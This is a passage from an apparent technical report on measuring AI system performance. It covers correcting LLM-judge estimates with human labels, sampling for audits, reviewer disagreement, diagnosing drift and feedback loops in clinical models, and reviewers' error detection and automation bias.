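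Here f is the judge's score (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), and Y is the human label. The first sum covers the N cases that only the judge scored, and the second covers the n cases that people labelled as well. The first term is therefore the judge's raw rate and the second is its average error. If the judge flags 6% of conversations, and its flags exceed the true problems by 2.7 percentage points in the human-checked sample, the estimate is 3.3%. The 95% interval is:

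θ ± 1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

The two σ² terms are the variances of the judge's error and of its score. Because N is large, the width depends almost entirely on the variance of the judge's error and the number of human labels.

The basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be random draws from the same population. It also requires a judge that was not trained or tuned on the labelled cases, because that would make the judge's error on them look too small. The method assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy. Survey statisticians already knew this formula for an average as the "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

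In the audit above, staff read flagged conversations at a much higher rate than the others, so the formula has to be applied to each group separately. Among flagged conversations, the judge's rate is 100% and its average error is 60 points, so the corrected rate is 40%. Among the rest, the judge's rate is zero and its average error is −1 point, so the corrected rate is 1%.

### When the correction saves labels

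A valid correction can still give a wider interval than the human labels alone. Without a judge, the width of the interval depends on σ²_Y, the variance of the human labels, so PPI helps only if the judge's error varies less than the labels do. The judge in the audit fails this condition. If staff had read 1,000 conversations entirely at random, the variance of the judge's error, σ²_{f−Y}, would be about 0.045 and σ²_Y about 0.032, so they would have done better to ignore the judge.

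A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

θ = (average human label) + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

With λ = 0 this ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. When there are many unlabelled cases, the best λ is the covariance of the judge's scores and the human labels, divided by the variance of the scores. For the judge in the audit it is about 0.39, which is also the gap between the 40% and 1% problem rates. The methods compare as follows when staff can read 1,000 conversations:

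| How staff choose and use the 1,000 conversations | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | ±1.11 |
| Random sample, PPI | ±1.32 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±0.96 |
| 300 flagged and 700 unflagged | ±0.77 |

Without a judge, staff would have to read about 2,100 conversations to reach the last margin. Much of the reduction in reading comes from using the judge to choose which conversations they read.

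PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the scarce human labels, which can make the result worse than using those labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when this happens in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed data, the correlation between judge and human must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid this, where n is the number of human labels. That is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. They also found that using the same labels to set λ and estimate the rate tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels into two halves avoids this problem but requires a somewhat better judge.

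The savings also have an upper limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that with random sampling and yes-or-no scores, no unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge and human. In the audit ρ is about 0.52, so 1,000 random labels combined with the judge's scores could be as informative as at most 1,360 labels alone. If the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it judges, the factor cannot exceed two. This is a problem for a company that wants to use an existing model to assess a newer and better one.

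Dorner and colleagues then measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit is less strict when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

A high rate of agreement with humans does not solve these problems. The judge's verdict in the audit matches the human verdict on about 95.5% of conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would match it on 96.7%.

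### Experiments on correcting automated judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the corrections on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. They took 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, also pick winners. The corrections could use the human verdicts for only a randomly chosen tenth of the comparisons. The researchers repeated this random selection 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 90% interval contained the true win rate.

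The judges were weak. Their sensitivity (the share of actual positives they marked as positive) and specificity (the share of actual negatives they marked as negative) added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval from the raw scores never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. Ordinary PPI was also reliable, but its intervals were 35 to 44 points wide.

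These corrected intervals account for the judges' bias, but they are wide. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 human verdicts alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points, so a researcher who discarded the judges' scores would have lost no precision. That fits the threshold from Mani and colleagues, which is a correlation of about 0.15 for 49 labels, since the weakest judges had a correlation with humans of about 0.14. A better judge or a larger sample would make the case for correction stronger.

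Reviewers may label individual messages when the company wants to know what share of conversations have a problem. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to a similar mismatch, where people label single documents but the metric scores a whole search query. The researchers validated the method on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users.

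### Which cases people should read

How staff should divide their reading between flagged and unflagged conversations depends on their purpose. To help affected users, they should start with the flagged ones, where they find a problem in two of every five conversations, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. To measure the overall rate of problems, they should read from each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group's conversations that have a problem. For the audit, this gives about 240 flagged and 760 unflagged conversations. The actual split of 300 and 700 measures the rate almost as precisely.

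The judge's two error rates are unknown at the start, so some human labels have to go into a pilot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting human labels for about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, estimating the error rates from them, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

Staff can use a second model to find where the first judge is more likely to have missed problems. Suppose the second model flags 4,000 of the 94,000 conversations that the first judge passed, and these contain 480 of the 940 missed problems. Staff could treat these 4,000 as a third group and read 280 conversations that the first judge flagged, 120 that only the second model flagged, and 600 that neither flagged. The margin of error falls from 0.77 to 0.66 points with no extra reading. To weight the results back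 to all conversations, staff have to pick at random within each group and record the groups' sizes.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model, which uses disagreement between models to guide radiologists on individual scans. The main tool looks for bleeding in the brain, and the hospital usually cannot inspect its workings because it is a commercial product. Five other models, trained for the same task, read the same scan. The share that agree with the main tool serves as a confidence score, and a low score prompts the radiologist to look more closely or ask a colleague.

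The developers tested the system on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, the benefit of the warnings clearly outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare. For example, suppose the tool reports no bleed on 1,000 scans, but 5 contain one. If the other models flag 4 of those 5 and 8% of the rest, the radiologist gets 4 useful warnings and about 80 false alarms. The developers weighed accuracy against false alarms but did not observe how radiologists respond to the warnings at work.

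Five models did better than one, with most of the benefit reached at four or five. The remaining errors were typically on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds. If all six models miss the same bleed, their agreement means nobody receives a warning. The system also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would therefore miss the errors its models share, so it also needs to review a random sample of the cases where they agree.

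In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for a future in which AI could report normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK law currently requires a human to sign every report. Hospitals now audit quality by looking for discrepancies between readings, which is impossible when no human has read the X-ray. Waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because staff report few of the adverse events that involve medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has called normal. They also suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays to keep their judgement calibrated, and the same readings might serve both purposes.

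The article does not say how many X-rays the audit would need, but a standard rule gives an estimate. If radiologists read n random X-rays and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, they would need about 300 X-rays with no misses to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000.

Reading random messages is impractical for finding very rare problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Someone who read 700 random messages would almost certainly find none, and finding none in 3,000 would only show that the rate was below 0.1%, ten times the estimate. It is more practical to set the automated filter to catch as many cases as possible and accept many false positives, which OpenAI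 says it does to some extent. However, the number of cases the filter misses is still poorly known.

### When human reviewers disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human reviewers don't disagree, or that a protocol agreed in advance resolves their disagreements. But in OpenAI's study, published on 27 October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations and agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

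How good that is depends on how often they would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each call half the responses undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 74% agreement gives a kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, of 0.48. If each calls only 15% undesirable, chance agreement is 74.5%, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of about zero. OpenAI published the agreement percentages without a kappa and described the reliability as "fair".

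Reviewers can disagree because they make mistakes. If two reviewers are equally accurate and err independently, 74% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time. When problems are rare, much smaller error rates can distort the results. If the staff in the audit wrongly see a problem in 1% of harmless conversations, they will report about 7 problems in 700 unflagged conversations even if there are none. All 940 "missed" cases could then be reviewers' errors.

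A second reader is an easy remedy, because staff found only 127 problems. Rereading only those could only lower the estimate, so the second reader should also see some conversations that the first one passed. A third person should settle disagreements. None of the readers should see the judge's verdict before giving their own, since automation bias could lead them to copy it.

More reading does not help when experts disagree about the standard. Nash and colleagues point out that radiology has no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. What is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. Two radiologists could see the same shadow and disagree on whether the AI missed something. The institution has to choose a definition before the audit, and the miss rate it reports will partly reflect that choice. It can also estimate the miss rate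 under both a strict and a lenient definition. If both estimates lead to the same decision, the disagreement matters less.

### When the system or the judge changes

Human labels are expensive, but reusing old ones can give a misleading estimate when the problem rate changes. Suppose that unsafe advice in the example becomes twice as common, at 6.7% of conversations, while the judge still catches 72% of problems and wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations. The share of conversations flagged rises only from 6% to 8.3%. If staff apply last month's problem rates, 40% for flagged conversations and 1% for the rest, they get an estimate of 4.2%. This is far too low because problems are now more common among both flagged and unflagged conversations.

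A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening handles this case:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 96.3%, this method gives the correct rate of 6.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend it because it stays valid when the mix of cases changes, but it is less precise. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Chen and colleagues found that its 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the true value.

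Like black box shift estimation, the formula fails if the error rates change, and a new version of the chatbot may change them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the estimates can then be. It compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives Gemma's lead as estimated with each of two judges, and a negative number means Gemma appeared to be behind.

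| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong answer. Correcting with shared labels made the error worse. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting with separate labels gave the right direction but overestimated the gap, at about three times its true size. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the models almost tied, PPI++ came within about a point of the truth, while the shared labels still produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points.

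A company that compares its chatbot before and after an update faces the same problem as Fiedler. If it corrects the new version's scores with labels from the old version, it may report an improvement when the chatbot has become worse. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, which requires at least some new labels for every new version.

An updated judge is easier to deal with because the old human labels are still correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early paper on the method (2023), warned that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate if the judge model changes. If a new judge flags 9,000 conversations a week instead of 6,000, the increase alone doesn't show whether the chatbot has deteriorated. As Fiedler notes, staff can measure the new judge's errors by running it on conversations they have already labelled, without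 having to read any new ones.

Staff do have to account for how they chose those conversations. Suppose the new judge catches 114 of the 120 problems among the old flags, and 4 of the 7 that the old judge missed. Without weighting, that is 118 out of 127, or 93%. But each of the 120 represents 20 conversations, and each of the 7 represents about 134. With those weights, the new judge catches 84% of problems. If engineers used the labelled conversations to improve the new judge, even the weighted figure will be too high, and staff will need a fresh sample.

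Running both judges on the same few weeks of conversations shows how much of a jump in flags comes from the change of judge. This works only if the definition of a problem has stayed the same. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions as well as its tools, and warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. When a definition changes, the old labels may be wrong under the new one, so people have to reread at least some of the old conversations before comparing the two periods.

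## Finding the cause of a change

When monitoring shows that a system's performance has changed, statistical tests give limited help in finding the cause, because very different causes can produce the same rise in errors. According to *WATCH* (2025), a paper on sequential testing, existing tests often cannot diagnose the cause of a shift. Investigators therefore work out what else they would see if each possible explanation were true, then look for evidence that fits one and not the others.

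### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to see | A check that helps to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A data fault, such as a broken feed | Missing, outdated or impossible values, often from a particular date | Repair the data and rerun the same cases |
| A changed population | A different mix of cases, with steady performance within each group | Recalculate the figure for the original group |
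| A changed model or software | A shift that starts with a release | Run the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Changed user behaviour | More or fewer overrides, although the outputs are as good as before | Ask experts to rate old and new outputs without telling them which is which |
| A feedback effect | Outcomes that differ from predictions mainly where people acted on the output | Withhold the output from some cases at random |

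If performance has fallen within every group and none of these checks explains why, the relation between inputs and correct outputs may have changed. Confirming this requires new labels.

A change can have more than one cause. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney blockage, in infants. The model got worse during a silent trial, in which a model runs on real patients but doctors do not see its output. Because the predictions were hidden, they could not have changed anyone's behaviour or treatment decisions, which ruled out two explanations. The decline came from a combination of the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys, and the format of the data, so converting the files would probably have solved only part of the problem.

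Sometimes the system itself changes who uses it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that works less well for them. The product's average error rate could then fall even though the product hasn't improved for anyone.

A software update can change which people a system affects. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes simulated updates to models at two US academic medical centres. Adding laboratory results changed which patients triggered alerts, and some alerts disappeared. The study did not establish that losing these alerts would have harmed patients. But a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same cases, list the patients whose alerts disappeared, and ask a doctor to review their cases.

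### How practitioners trace a fault

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked people who run machine-learning systems how they investigate such changes. They held seven focus groups, each lasting 54 to 82 minutes, with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Most participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The participants described real incidents, including how each problem was discovered and how they found its cause.

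| Information that teams recorded | Sessions, out of 7 | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions, such as the share of positive ones | 6 | Shows that something has changed, but rarely where |
| Inputs as the model received them | 5 | Reveals missing values and changes in the population |
| Actions that followed from the predictions | 4 | Reveals outdated thresholds and faulty decision rules |
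| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 | Shows whether the system has the intended effect |
| Figures for separate customer groups | 4 | Shows whether a change is local or general |
| A graph of how data flows through the system | 2 | Leads from a symptom back to its source |

Data faults were the main kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team saw its predictions shift for every customer group, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. Outside events tend to affect some groups more than others, as when a national holiday changes sales in one country. A shift in every group therefore suggested an internal fault, and the team traced the shift to an outage in a system that supplied its data. Other faults were much less obvious, and one team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

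The two groups with data-flow graphs could follow a problem upstream step by step. In one case, the graph showed which filter had caused a drop in the number of samples. A team without such a graph needed "a pretty busy two weeks" to trace a rise in false positives to a configuration change in an early stage of data processing.

Teams often had the relevant information but had not connected it to their alarms. For example, they recorded software versions and settings, but no tool automatically matched a sudden shift to the change just before it. Different teams also owned different parts of the system, so the people who noticed a problem often couldn't see the part that caused it. Few teams recorded outside events such as marketing campaigns, so they relied on business analysts to explain shifts from memory.

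Some teams could not tell temporary changes from lasting ones, which made automatic retraining risky. One participant described models that retrained on data from a passing event and then performed worse when the event ended.

Focus groups can reveal what people look at first, where they get stuck, and which informal habits no dashboard records, but not how common each fault is or whether teams with data-flow graphs find faults faster. Leest and colleagues did not watch anyone investigate a fault or compare the accounts with alert settings or incident records. Participants could describe only the faults they had noticed, and may have misdiagnosed some of them. No session covered healthcare or education, where the people affected and the rules on experimenting with them are different.

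### When a successful alert looks like a failing model

A feedback effect is particularly hard to recognise because the records can look just as they would if the model were wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a 40% risk of a serious complication. The hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so all 1,000 trigger an alert. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and 200 patients have the complication instead of 400. When the predictions are compared with the outcomes, the model appears to overstate the risk twofold.

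If developers retrain the model on these records, it will give similar patients a 20% risk. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, doctors no longer give the treatment, and the 400 events return.

| Period | Predicted risk | Alert | Events per 1,000 patients | How the model appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alerts | 40% | No | 400 | Accurate |
| With the alerts | 40% | Yes | 200 | Overstates risk twofold |
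| After retraining | 20% | No | 400 | Understates risk twofold |

Retraining again would raise the prediction to 40% and restart the cycle.

The hospital would also record 200 events if the patients' underlying risk had fallen to 20%, for example because nursing had improved. In that case retraining would be the right response. The hospital could tell the two explanations apart by looking at patients just below the alert threshold. Better nursing should have helped these patients too, but the alerts should not have, because these patients never triggered them.

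The hospital could also check how often doctors followed the alerts, as Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues suggest in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). If doctors treated only 100 of the 1,000 patients, the alerts would have prevented about 20 events, so something else must explain most of the drop. But if they treated nearly everyone, the model may only appear to have declined because treatment prevented the events it predicted.

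Ansari, Baur and Admon measured how large this illusion can be in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). They took a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered the patient records to simulate doctors responding to it. In the altered records, some flagged patients who had gone untreated received treatment, which prevented the event for some of them. The model's predictions stayed the same, but as treatment became more frequent and effective, its measured AUROC fell as low as 0.24, far worse than guessing. This happened because the patients with the highest scores had become the least likely to have the event.

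Retraining on such records can do lasting damage to a model. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that, in a simulation of intensive-care models, a model that predicts death lost 9 to 39% specificity after one retraining, at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. It therefore raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. Another system's alerts can have a similar effect. A mortality model lost 8 to 15% specificity when researchers built it after a model for kidney injury was in use. Investigators therefore need to know about every system that influenced a patient's treatment, not just the one they are checking.

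Kim and colleagues also studied the decision to retrain, in *Monitoring strategies for continuous evaluation of deployed clinical prediction models* (2025). El Arab and colleagues report that this study showed that successful models can appear to get worse, and that monitoring that accounts for feedback could avoid harmful retraining. Like the tests on past hospital records, this methodological evidence does not establish that the approach works in live care.

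### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

Feedback can also make a harmful system look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

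Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| The model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model ranks patients better because the gap between the two groups has widened. A monitor that tracked only the AUROC would record an improvement.

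The direction of the change in AUROC can still be informative if investigators know whom the hospital used to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what it means in each case:

| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
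| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row of the table and the successful alert in the last. These rules hold only when the model adds one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge, in retrospect, models that a hospital introduced without a proper evaluation.

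Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group of patients in which only 20% survived. But the same check would also have flagged the successful alert. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it for treatment decisions, its use has made no difference to outcomes. Either each patient's treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A loss of calibration can therefore mean that a model is helping, harming or out of date.

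Retraining would then hide the harm. The model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, its calibration would recover, and the case for treating these patients would look even weaker. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop with ECMO, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO technology improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

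The alert example moves back and forth because treatment goes to patients predicted to do badly, so successful treatment removes the reason for treating them. The ECMO example gets stuck because treatment goes to patients predicted to do well. Predictive policing can get stuck in a similar way. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) cites research in which continual retraining on observed crime repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate.

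### Withholding outputs at random

The most direct way to measure a feedback effect is to hide the system's output for a random group and track their outcomes. If the hospital in the alert example withheld a random tenth of its alerts, about 40 of the 100 patients in that group would have the complication. The 95% interval would be roughly 30% to 50%, which would rule out a true risk of 20%. The same method would reveal the harm from the radiotherapy policy, because patients whose doctors did not see the prediction would still receive radiotherapy and more of them would survive.

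However, about 20 of those 100 patients would have a complication that an alert could have prevented. Ansari and colleagues describe the method as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and note that it becomes harder to justify once clinicians treat the system as part of standard care. Practitioners in the focus groups faced the same problem. Teams in two sessions already withheld action from a small share of cases, but teams in two others could not do so because of regulation or business risk.

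*Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* (2024) explains that the patients doctors leave untreated are disproportionately people with a low predicted risk, and that the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. A monitor that uses only untreated patients may raise too many false alarms if it ignores these effects.

Weighting the ignored alerts by how often doctors ignore them does not solve the problem either. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains that doctors' decisions probably depend on things the records leave out. For example, a doctor might ignore an alert because the patient looks well. When software withholds alerts at random, the probability of withholding one is known exactly. If it withholds one in ten, each patient whose alert was withheld represents ten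 patients, and the 40 events in the example represent 400.

### Estimating what would have happened

Causal adjustment tries to recover the same information without withholding anything. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the model's alerts have prevented and add them back. For the share of alerted patients who would have had the event without the model, known as the positive predictive value, the calculation is:

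PPV = P(D given A) − CE(M) / P(A)

Here D is the event, A is an alert, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the event rate among all patients. That effect comes from the treatment that the alerts prompt:

CE(M) = CE(I after) × P(I after) − CE(I before) × P(I before)

P(I) is the share of patients who receive the treatment, and CE(I) is the treatment's average effect on those patients, before or after the model is introduced.

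Suppose the 1,000 alerted patients are among 10,000 in the hospital, and nobody received the treatment before. Now 10% receive it, and it lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so CE(M) is −0.20 × 0.10, or −0.02. The observed event rate among alerted patients is 20%, but the corrected rate is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, which shows that the model was still accurate.

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, and ran the simulation 100 times with different responses to alerts. They tested four situations, including one in which a new treatment was introduced alongside the model and one in which another influence, such as a new biomarker, also led doctors to treat more patients. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. The corrected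 estimates stayed close to the true values in all four.

This is a favourable test, because the simulated clinicians, unlike real doctors, gave no weight to information that the model lacked. If doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker than their records suggest, treated patients will do worse than expected and the treatment will seem less effective than it is. In the example above, an estimated benefit of 15 points instead of 20 would give a corrected risk of 35% instead of 40%. Nobody can confirm from the records alone that they contain every relevant factor, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge. The error matters less when the model does not increase the number of treatments. If an intensive care unit is always full, for example, alerts can change which patients get beds but not how many.

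The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, so the correction may fail if doctors can see the risk scores of patients below the alert threshold. The method currently handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not suit a system that updates a patient's risk every hour.

### Following patients' outcomes

A hospital can also check whether patients are doing better, regardless of the model's accuracy. In the alert example, patients do better because complications fall from 400 to 200, even though the model's calibration worsens. In the radiotherapy example, the AUROC rises but survival falls from 40% to 20%.

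It is hard to know whether the model caused a change in complications. They may fall because of the season or another improvement in care. If they don't fall, the model may still be accurate, but doctors may not trust it or there may be no effective treatment. The strongest design is a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or teams use the model and others do not. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

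Outcomes also arrive too late to be the only way to detect a problem. *Validation is not enough* (2026) recommends using signals that don't need labels for early warning, and outcomes to confirm that something is wrong. If the system influences treatment, that confirmation can be misleading unless the hospital also records who received an alert and what the doctor did next.

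## Experiments on how well people review AI output

Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI systems in use and found that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The sampling methods described earlier also rely on people, because they treat the human verdict as correct. Researchers can test this assumption by giving reviewers outputs that include known errors and counting how many errors they catch.

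### Detecting an error and deciding to reject

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs and rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong (100) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| Output is good (9,900) | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct acceptances |

The reviewer rejects 575 outputs, but only 80 of those rejections (about 14%) are correct. As in the audit of the automated judge, false alarms outnumber hits, and accuracy is misleading because the reviewer judges 95% of outputs correctly, while someone who accepted everything unread would judge 99% correctly.

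Signal detection theory replaces accuracy with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from good ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The reviewer above has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they see errors more clearly or because they have become more suspicious, and that these causes need different remedies.

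The next table shows what happens if the reviewer's ability stays the same and only the criterion changes.

| Evidence needed to reject | Errors caught, out of 100 | Good outputs rejected, out of 9,900 | Share of rejections that are right | Best if a miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 60 | 126 | 32% | 8 |
| Some | 80 | 495 | 14% | 36 |
| A little | 95 | 1,980 | 5% | 270 |

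The last column uses a standard result, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies to people working with automated systems. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a good one:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

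When errors are rare, β is high, so a reviewer who lets doubtful outputs through may be making a sensible choice. But if a miss could kill someone, even the 5% in the bottom row may be acceptable.

Screening outputs with an automated judge first makes a reviewer's rejections more reliable. In the earlier audit, 40% of the conversations that the judge flagged were unsafe. Among those conversations, a reviewer who again rejected 80% of unsafe ones and 5% of safe ones would be right in 91% of rejections. In practice the reviewer's rates would probably be worse, because a person may also misjudge the harmless conversations that the judge wrongly flagged.

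### When errors are rare

People also tend to change their criterion when they seldom find anything, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. Taking the majority vote of seven students made this worse, because voting reduces errors only if each voter is right more than half the time. For example, if seven independent voters each miss 60% of cases, their majority misses 71%.

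Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also labelled images with known answers, which were mixed in with the others, and received feedback on them. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

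Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped more. Without the extra cancerous feedback images, groups of nine who voted yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells. When the researchers averaged probabilities and recalibrated them against the images with known answers, the groups missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. These users labelled images without any AI suggestion, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI output.

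When one kind of case is rare, reviewers can make more mistakes on the common kind rather than missing more of the rare kind. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies that an AI had passed to humans. People who saw a heavily skewed mix were less accurate on the common type than people who saw a more balanced one. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of the same answer. A reviewer with that expectation might reject good outputs because so few had been wrong. An organisation therefore has to measure both its reviewers' misses and their false alarms.

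### When reviewers see the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer are also open to automation bias. They may overlook a problem that the system failed to flag, or follow incorrect advice from it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

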